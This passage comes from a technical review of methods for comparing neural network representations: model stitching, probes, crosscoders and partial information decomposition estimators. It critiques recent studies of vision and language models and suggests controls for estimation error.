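For restricted stitches, Almudévar and Ortega define the usable information that B adds as the rise in loss from stitching, or zero if the loss doesn't rise. A single stitch tests only one direction. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitch, but the reverse may fail. They therefore require both directions to succeed and use the lower of the two accuracy ratios as their score.

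They also show that similarity on a fine-grained task guarantees similarity on every coarser one. If B adds nothing to A about which of 100 classes an image belongs to, it can't add anything about which of 20 groups of those classes the image is in, since the class determines the group. The most fine-grained task is to reconstruct the input.

They tested 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks of 14 designs. The accuracy ratios in the two directions were often similar, but they differed widely for many pairs. To test the claim about coarser tasks, they compared the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with its 20 official groups on the same networks. Similarity was higher for the groups, apart from rare exceptions among very similar pairs, which they attribute to noise in training the stitches. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because guessing is right 5 per cent of the time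 for 20 groups and 1 per cent for 100 classes. When one layer could reconstruct another almost perfectly, the accuracy ratio was nearly always above 0.95, but many layers that couldn't reconstruct each other also had ratios that high.

### What a successful stitch proves

The central theorem correctly states that a good enough stitch exists if B adds nothing once A is known. The converse is false, and its proof wrongly infers that B has nothing to add from the fact that A's loss is equal or lower. The colour network and the shape network are a counterexample when the label is whether the input is a red square.

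The shape network's final layers should give a probability of 1/2 for "square" and 0 for "circle", which leaves a loss of 0.5 bits. A stitch from the colour network can convert "red" into "square" and "blue" into "circle". The combined network then gives a probability of 1/2 for red images and 0 for blue ones. Its loss is also 0.5 bits, the lowest possible from colour alone. The reverse stitch works equally well. Yet someone who knows the colour still gains 0.5 bits from learning the shape.

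The error arises because no predictor in a stitching experiment reads both networks at once. An unrestricted stitch fails only if B has unique information in the sense of the Blackwell order. Otherwise, a noisy version of A would serve B's final layers as well as B's own activations do, and the best stitch does at least as well. Synergy alone therefore can't make an unrestricted stitch fail, whereas under the theorem it could, since conditional information is the sum of unique information and synergy. With an affine stitch, a failure may also mean that the right map isn't affine or that training didn't find it.

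Successful stitching in both directions shows that the networks carry equal amounts of information about the task, provided that each network's final layers make the best use of its activations. MMI would therefore count all of that information as shared, but other measures might not, as with the red square. If B adds nothing once A is known, the upper and lower bounds on redundancy coincide, so the non-negative measures agree. If A also adds nothing once B is known, all the information is shared. The non-negative measures therefore disagree only about partial overlap, but two successful stitches don't prove that the overlap is complete.

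The guarantee for coarser tasks also depends on conditional information. The colour and shape networks each carry 1 bit about the coloured shape, so their losses on it are equal. If the label is only the shape, the shape network has no loss and the colour network is no better than guessing.

### Stitching networks that use different cues

Experiments confirm that stitching can succeed between networks with little in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that rely on different features, perform different tasks or process different kinds of data. In one experiment, the images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. They successfully stitched networks that classified by colour alone into a network that ignored colour and classified by the digit's shape.

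That result is less damaging to stitching than it seems, because the colour determines the digit in those images and both networks therefore carry all the information about the label. Redundancy would be complete under every measure with non-negative atoms, and no analysis of those images with that label could tell the networks apart. Distinguishing them would require images in which colour and digit vary independently.

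Other experiments by Smith and colleagues avoid this objection. They trained a stitch on plain patches of colour, each of ten colours assigned to a digit, and fed the result into a network trained only on grey digits. The combined network classified every patch correctly, whereas the digit network scored 99.0 per cent on its own task. They also replaced the first network with clusters of random noise, one for each class. When they stitched these clusters into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for that network on real photographs. A photograph network stitched into a birdsong network scored 88.4 per cent when joined just before the final classifier, but only 15.4 per cent when joined near the start.

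Smith and colleagues argue that a stitch needs only well-separated clusters, which it can send to the regions that the second network assigns to different classes. They acknowledge that these experiments depart from normal practice, because the stitch learns a task that the second network never learned. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found an odd result in the normal setting, where late layers of one small image network stitched well into much earlier layers of another. They suggest that the stitch finds some other input that happens to produce the right output, instead of the activations that the second network normally receives at that layer.

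One remedy is to train the stitch to reproduce B's activations directly. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites evidence that this is often more reliable for comparing representations, because training on the task alone can produce activations unlike any that B normally has. It also reports that large vision models trained separately on different data can be stitched reliably if the stitch is trained appropriately.

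Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg propose a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025). For each training image, they adjust random noise until A's representation of it nearly matches A's representation of the image. They train the stitch on these synthetic images to make the combined network's responses match B's. If B depends on something that A ignores, B's response to a synthetic image will differ from its response to the original, and the stitch will learn the wrong map. They measure how well the combined network agrees with B on each ordinary test image, which is more informative than comparing overall accuracy.

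In one test by Athanasiadis and colleagues, network A had learned to classify photographs by a coloured pixel that revealed the class, while network B had learned from normal photographs. The two appeared highly similar at deep layers under ordinary stitching, but their agreement fell to chance under the stricter test. Agreement fell much less for two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The synthetic images help because they separate cues that occur together in the training data. Athanasiadis and colleagues admit that nobody has an independent standard for functional similarity, so the main argument for their method is that it gives the expected answer in cases like these.

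### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept label from a network's activations. If probes on two networks have the same average loss, the networks have equal amounts of usable information about the label, but they don't necessarily share the concept. Under MMI, all of this information counts as shared. The same is true under I_min if the networks are equally informative about each value of the label.

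The photograph network and the drawing network, for example, would pass this test for colour. Equal accuracy doesn't even guarantee equal information, because a probe whose predictions are certain for some inputs and at chance for others can have the same accuracy as one whose predictions are moderately confident for every input.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to find out whether one representation adds to another. One probe reads only the first representation, and a second probe reads both. The drop in loss is the usable information that the second representation adds:

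I_V(B → Y | A) = H_V(Y | A) − H_V(Y | A, B)

For the photograph and drawing networks, a probe on one network extracts 0.189 bits about colour and a probe on both extracts 0.5 bits, because the colour is certain whenever the networks agree. The second network therefore adds 0.311 bits, whereas an exact copy of the first would add none. Conditional probing can distinguish these two cases, which ordinary probes can't, and it provides the test that stitching lacks. But it doesn't separate unique information from synergy. Under BROJA, all 0.311 bits would be synergy, while under a measure that gives zero redundancy here, 0.189 of them would be unique.

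*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* applies a similar check to mistakes.

The 2026 paper trained linear detectors to recognise from activations when two models share an error. Across 354 combinations of models and tasks, the detectors reached an average score of 0.824, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that read only the better of the two models did slightly better than one that read both, by 0.012 or 0.014 depending on the type of detector. Each model's activations thus signal its own errors, and reading both together adds nothing. This is good evidence against synergy that a linear detector could use, but little evidence against exclusive-or synergy, which linear detectors can't find.

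### Features matched across networks

Unlike stitches and probes, sparse autoencoders don't need a task or a label. They rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers compare networks by training one dictionary for several of them.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each model i has its own encoder and each model j its own decoder, but all of them use the same code Z:

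Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾)), and reconstruction of model j = Z · D⁽ʲ⁾

Here A⁽ⁱ⁾ is the table of model i's activations, and TopK keeps only the largest values. Each model's code has to reconstruct the activations of all the models, so training favours features that can be extracted from every model.

A crosscoder also has one code and a separate decoder for each model, but its encoder reads all the models together. Each feature has a decoder vector in every model, which describes what the feature contributes to that model's activations. Researchers classify features by the relative length of these vectors:

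‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1/2 means the feature is shared, and a value near 1 or 0 means it belongs to only one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses this score.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that such labels can be wrong. They compared a small Gemma model before and after its training as a chat assistant. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the original. They identify two causes:

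- Complete shrinkage: the training objective penalises long decoder vectors (an L1 penalty), so it can reduce a feature's vector to zero in the model where the feature is weaker.
- Latent decoupling: the original model contains the same information, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from a different combination of features.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculate how strongly each supposedly chat-only feature should be scaled to fit the original model's activations, then divide by the same figure for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They found far fewer errors with a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features (BatchTopK).

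They also added features to the original model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest relative length closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions for the first few tokens, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, relative length didn't identify the features that mattered. Even the improved method doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that now responds to different text.

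Crosscoders can also miss features that are exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that the objective rewards features that help to reconstruct both models, so training finds shared features first and exclusive ones late. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but generally produced more false positives. The researcher sets the size of the reserved parts in advance, so the number of exclusive features in the dictionary doesn't measure how many the models actually have.

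In real models, they checked exclusivity with a stitch, using a linear map to carry a feature's direction from one model to the other. They then amplified the feature in both models and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Between a Llama model and a Qwen model, the reserved features transferred less well than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. One of Qwen's reserved features was associated with alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one of Llama's with American exceptionalism. As with any stitch, a failed transfer could also mean that no linear map was suitable.

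*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) likewise concludes that standard crosscoders overestimate sharing. It compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. The crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared, but many of them had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and some had opposite directions. These angles are weak evidence of overestimated sharing if the models were trained separately, because their neurons then have no common axes. Rotating one model's activations would change the angles without changing the information in the activations.

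A different approach checks whether a feature is active on the same inputs in both models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts the activations of several language models into a common format and trains one dictionary of 32,768 features on the result. For 590 of these features, it compares the inputs that activate the feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, where 1 means identical sets of inputs and 0 means none in common. The paper's examples come from the features with high overlap, so they are not typical of the dictionary.

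These methods use different rules for what counts as shared. None of them measures redundancy in bits, so the correspondences in the table are loose.

| Method | A feature counts as shared if | Closest redundancy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Universal sparse autoencoder | any one model supplies it, and it helps to reconstruct all of them | Gács-Körner type, with errors allowed |
| Crosscoder with relative length | it contributes similar amounts to both models' activations | MMI, with the feature as the target |
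| Scaling test by Minder and colleagues | it fits both models' activations about equally well | MMI, with the feature as the target |
| Transfer test by Jiralerspong and Bricken | a linear map carries its effect to the other model | one-way stitching |
| Overlap of inputs | the same inputs activate it in both models | case-by-case comparison, as in the pointwise measures |

The photograph and drawing networks show how much the rule matters. Suppose one network has a feature for red that is active only in photographs, and the other has one active only in drawings. No input activates both features, and a crosscoder with a large enough dictionary would learn two exclusive features. Colour probes would still do equally well on both networks.

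## What can be estimated from real activations

The exact figures for the colour and shape networks come from tables that list every probability. Nobody has such a table for a layer of a real network. Even if each of 100 neurons could only be on or off, the layer would have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. A typical study has a few thousand images, which is too few to estimate the probability of each pattern, so even a measure that is right in principle can be impossible to calculate.

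Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. Suppose two unrelated variables each have ten equally common values, and a researcher treats the frequencies in a sample as the true probabilities. The true mutual information is zero, but the estimate is 1.17 bits on average with 50 samples and 0.06 bits with 1,000.

Most measures began as formulas for discrete tables. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* lists the measures that other researchers have since extended to continuous data. Liardi and colleagues add some measures that have only a Gaussian version.

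| Measure | Sources | Continuous data |
|---|---|---|
| MMI | any number | yes, with any estimator of mutual information |
| I_min and PM | any number | yes, in generalised versions |
| RDR | any number | yes, at a finite resolution |
| CCS and Blackwell redundancy | any number | the definitions carry over |
| SX | any number | yes, after a choice of scale |
| BROJA | 2 | yes, with Gaussian or neural estimators |
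| Gaussian deficiency measure | 2 | Gaussian only |
| DEP and IG | 2 | Gaussian versions |

A partial information decomposition can be defined for continuous variables without having an estimator that works for hundreds of neurons. With real activations, the meaning of an estimate also depends partly on the estimator. The exact mutual information between the activations and a label often equals the label's full entropy, so a lower estimate is closer to a measure of the information that the estimator can extract.

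### The Gaussian route

If the data are Gaussian, the covariances determine every quantity in the decomposition. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, use this to calculate BROJA:

1. They write each source as a linear function of the target plus noise, and rescale the variables so that the target and each source's noise have unit variance and no internal correlations.
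2. The two source-target pairs determine both linear functions. Only the correlation between the two sources' noise remains free.
3. Gradient descent looks for the noise correlation that minimises the information the two sources jointly carry about the target. After each step, the algorithm moves the result back to a valid covariance matrix.
4. The minimum is the sum of redundancy and both unique atoms, and subtraction gives the four atoms.

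In symbols, the third step finds

min ½ · log₂ det(I + HᵀΣ⁻¹H),

where H contains both linear functions and Σ is the covariance of all the noise. Two layers of 100 neurons leave 10,000 numbers to optimise, whereas the size of a discrete table grows exponentially with the number of neurons. To test the method in high dimensions, Venkatesh and colleagues joined independent copies of a small system until the target and both sources had 128 dimensions each. Every atom should double when the system doubles, and the estimates did so with small relative errors.

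The search considered only Gaussian joint distributions, so at first it was only guaranteed to give an upper limit on BROJA's unique information. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues proved in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) that the limit is exact if each source is jointly Gaussian with the target. Among all distributions with the same covariances, the Gaussian one leaves the most uncertainty about the target once the sources are known, so replacing any candidate with its Gaussian counterpart never increases the information the two sources jointly carry about the target. Their algorithm, Thin-PID, had errors below 10⁻¹² on examples with known answers, compared with more than 10⁻⁸ for the 2023 method, and was over ten times as fast as that method when both sources had more than 100 dimensions.

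Those errors were calculated with known covariances. If a researcher instead estimates the covariances from 100 samples of a ten-dimensional target and two ten-dimensional sources, all unrelated to one another, the sources appear to carry about 1.7 bits about the target. With 1,000 samples, they appear to carry about 0.15 bits. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate this bias in the joint information, subtract it, and reduce the sum of redundancy and unique information by the same fraction as the joint information. In 100 random draws from ten-dimensional systems, the correction brought the atoms close to their true values. They call the correction heuristic because nobody has proved that the bias divides in this proportion.

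They then applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The mice saw images flashed for 250 milliseconds and had to lick for water when the image changed. The target was activity in the primary visual cortex, and the sources were activity in two higher visual areas. For each area, the researchers counted spikes in 50-millisecond windows and kept the top ten principal components, the directions in which activity varied most. Across 40 mice, the higher areas had significantly more redundancy about the primary area after an image change than after a repeat. The difference remained when they divided redundancy by the joint information.

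Keeping ten components made the estimates feasible, but it can miss a concept that accounts for little of a layer's variance, as CKA can. The estimated redundancy about that concept will then be close to zero even if both networks represent it clearly.

### How a Gaussian assumption removes the disagreement

If the target is a single number and the data are Gaussian, I_min, BROJA and the projection measure of Harder and colleagues all equal MMI. Suppose two models' outputs have correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with a person's ratings, and so carry 0.737 and 0.322 bits about the ratings. All four measures give 0.322 bits of redundancy, 0.415 bits of unique information for the better model and none for the other. These values are the same whether the two models make the same errors or independent ones.

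Agreement among four measures under a fitted Gaussian model therefore does not show that the result is robust. Under the Gaussian assumption, the measures identify which model carries less information rather than what the models share.

MMI and BROJA can disagree again if the target has several dimensions. In one version of an example from Venkatesh and colleagues, the target consists of two independent numbers. One source represents the first number strongly and the second weakly, and the other source does the reverse. The strong signal carries 1.66 bits and the weak one 0.5, so each source carries 2.16 bits about the target. MMI counts all 2.16 bits as shared. BROJA finds 0.5 bits of redundancy for each number, or 1 bit in total, with 1.16 bits unique to each source.

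### Nearest neighbours and the choice of scale

Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume a particular distribution. They use the distance from a point to its closest samples to estimate how densely the data lie around it. The continuous version of SX adapts a nearest-neighbour estimator that Kraskov and colleagues developed for mutual information.

SX measures the information in the statement "source one has this value or source two has that value". For continuous data, each exact value has zero probability, so one has to consider small neighbourhoods around the values. The chance that both sources fall into their neighbourhoods becomes negligible as these shrink, and the density of the "or" statement is simply the sum

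f(x₁) + f(x₂).

The estimator has to find how much more common the target's actual value is near either source value than in the data as a whole.

However, adding two densities requires a common scale. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* gives the example of body height in centimetres and in feet, where one variable needs rescaling. Rescaling a source does not change the information it carries, but it can change the redundancy. Multiplying the first source by a very large number spreads it out and makes its density negligible in the sum, so the redundancy approaches all the information in the second source. Multiplying the second source instead makes the redundancy approach all the information in the first.

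This is a serious problem for comparing networks, whose layers may differ in both scale and width. The densities of a 50-neuron layer and a 100-neuron layer don't have the same units. If the sources are single variables, standardising them or replacing each value with its rank makes the result independent of the original scale. The choice still needs justification because it affects the redundancy. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions, where a sample's nearest neighbours may be almost as far away as the other samples. The paper demonstrates the estimator on a simulated energy management system, which is a much easier case than a wide layer of activations.

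### Neural estimates of BROJA

*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to estimate BROJA for general continuous data. The method converts every variable to ranks and fits each source-target pair with a copula, a function that describes how the two variables depend on each other. A small neural network then adjusts the remaining dependence between the sources to minimize the conditional mutual information, while the dependence within each source-target pair stays fixed. The estimates closely matched the exact answers for Gaussian data.

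The method covered only one-dimensional sources and targets, and used 3,000 samples for each of its two model systems of neurons. A badly chosen copula can bias the result in either direction. Stopping the optimisation too early makes the estimate of unique information too high, and therefore the estimate of redundancy too low.

More recent methods can handle whole layers. Liang and colleagues published two in 2023 that remain in use. CVX solves the BROJA problem exactly for small discrete tables, and BATCH trains neural networks to approximate it for continuous sources and a discrete target. Zhao and colleagues introduced Flow-PID in 2025. It trains invertible networks, called normalizing flows, to make each source-target pair approximately Gaussian, and then applies Thin-PID. An invertible map leaves the true information unchanged, so errors come from an imperfect fit to the Gaussian form.

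One test started with Gaussian data with known atoms and distorted the data with invertible nonlinear functions. The sources had 100 and 60 dimensions and the target had 2.

| | Redundancy | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian method without flows | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

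Even with a million samples, the plain Gaussian method assigned the unique information to the wrong source. Venkatesh and colleagues found good agreement on simulated spike counts, so the method works on some non-Gaussian data but not all. Flow-PID identified the right source but missed more than half of the synergy and almost two thirds of the unique information.

Zhao and colleagues also compared Flow-PID with BATCH on data with discrete labels. In a system with a synergy of 0.56 and no redundancy, Flow-PID estimated a synergy of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.12, while BATCH estimated 0.15 and 0.11. In a purely redundant system with a true redundancy of 0.58, Flow-PID estimated 0.51 and BATCH estimated 0.29. Both methods therefore identify the main kind of information, but an estimated redundancy of around 0.1 may be estimator error.

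On real data, Flow-PID often gives much higher estimates of information than BATCH. Zhao and colleagues see this as an improvement, because models reach over 75 per cent accuracy on many datasets where BATCH's total is below 0.5. But 75 per cent accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label requires only 0.189 bits. Some of Flow-PID's totals are impossible. For MUStARD, a sarcasm-detection dataset, Flow-PID's four atoms for audio and text add up to 1.88, but a yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy. Flow-PID is designed for continuous targets, so its estimates for concept labels need particular caution.

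### Images and text in vision-language models

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) used BATCH to study 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources are the average embedding of the image and the average embedding of the text, and the target is the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. To find out what a model would answer from one source alone, they replaced the other source's embeddings with random noise of a similar scale.

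The researchers used four datasets and split each into a larger part for training the estimator and a smaller part for measuring the atoms. The largest, MMBench, had 3,246 and 1,083 questions, and the smallest, the medical dataset PMC-VQA, had 1,500 and 500. Models with more synergy were more accurate on MMBench and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. On the other two datasets, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43, and the text had more unique information. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). In the LLaVA-1.5 models, synergy stayed low while training aligned images with text, and rose when the models learned to follow instructions about images.

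Xiu and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with a second redundancy measure, but this probably matters little for most of their results. Redundancy and the image's unique information are consistently small, so the image alone carries little information about the answer. The MMI ceiling is therefore low, and non-negative measures can't differ much. POPE is a partial exception because many models have noticeable redundancy there. Co-information also tracks accuracy about as closely as synergy does, with correlations of −0.76 on MMBench and −0.70 on POPE.

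The estimation is also open to doubt because the model's answers to the image alone, the text alone and both together come from separate runs, which may not fit a single joint distribution. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that masking with noise only approximates a natural input with one source. In one illustrative question with four options, the atoms for the model Gemma3-4B add up to 2.44. A gain that large is possible on a single question, but the average gain can't exceed 2 bits, the maximum entropy of four options.

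They also varied how they summarised the embeddings and how they treated uncertain answers. In every variant, synergy on MMBench was 1.112 for one Qwen model and 1.088 for another. They interpret this as robustness, but getting the same values to three decimal places from a trained estimator with different inputs could also mean that the estimate depends almost entirely on the answer probabilities rather than the embeddings.

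### Steps in a language model's reasoning

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, look for steps in a chain of reasoning that repeat earlier ones. One source is the current step, the other is all the preceding steps, and the target is the final answer. A single chain gives only one sample, so a language model writes up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution with different numbers. A text encoder converts the steps and answers into embeddings, k-means clustering sorts each kind into 10 groups, and CVX calculates BROJA from the resulting table. A step counts as repetitive if its index is positive:

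index = R − η · max(U, S)

Here U is the current step's unique information, and η is a weight of at least 1.

On problems in which annotators had marked redundant steps, the index was right 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for embedding similarity and 48.4 per cent for a measure of information gain. The number of repetitive steps in a chain also correlated strongly with its length, at 0.73 to 0.95 for three models on school mathematics problems. That correlation is weak evidence, because the researchers counted repetitive steps without dividing by the total, and longer chains usually have more steps to count. They also averaged over groups of chains with similar lengths, which removes much of the variation between individual chains.

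Fifty samples are very few for a table with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells. If all three variables were unrelated and their groups equally common, each source would appear to carry 1.17 bits about the answer, and the two sources together 2.79 bits. Uneven groups would reduce this bias, but it could still be larger than the effects of interest.

Halder and colleagues did check different numbers of clusters, though on a problem with 1,000 samples. They conclude that the overall trends are stable, and redundancy remains the largest atom for the fifth step of that problem, but the index is less stable. The last column applies their formula with η = 1.25, the weight they used for this problem.

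| Clusters | Redundancy | Unique to step 5 | Synergy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.008 |

With 20 clusters, the step no longer counts as repetitive. The study doesn't test a second redundancy measure, but the published atoms are enough to calculate MMI for this step. With 10 clusters, replacing BROJA with MMI raises redundancy from 0.628 to 0.746 bits and the index from 0.151 to 0.410, so the step still counts as repetitive. In this example, the number of clusters matters more than the choice between BROJA and MMI.

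### Controls for estimation error

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels across images, which makes the true value of every atom zero, so any nonzero estimate is error. The shuffled data must have the same sample size, dimensions and clustering as the real data. Subtracting the shuffled estimate from the real one corrects the bias only approximately, because the bias can differ when the variables are related. Neither of the two 2026 studies reports this control, although it would be especially informative for tables built from 50 samples.

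A more specific test is to shuffle one source only among images with the same label. This preserves each source's joint distribution with the label, so redundancy and unique information must stay the same under BROJA, MMI, I_min and RDR. If a neural estimator gives a different redundancy after the shuffle, the difference is an optimisation error.

Researchers who sort activations into clusters should repeat the analysis with different numbers of clusters and different random starting points, at the sample size of the main experiment. More clusters preserve more detail but also increase sampling bias, and either can raise the estimated information. Repeating the analysis on half of the samples helps to separate the two effects. Halving the sample roughly doubles the bias, provided the bias is still fairly small, but doesn't change how much detail the clusters preserve.

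It also helps to test the estimator on a case with a known answer. If the sources are a network and its exact copy, BROJA should give no unique information and no synergy. Adding up the atoms takes almost no extra computation, and if the total exceeds the label's entropy, the estimate is wrong.
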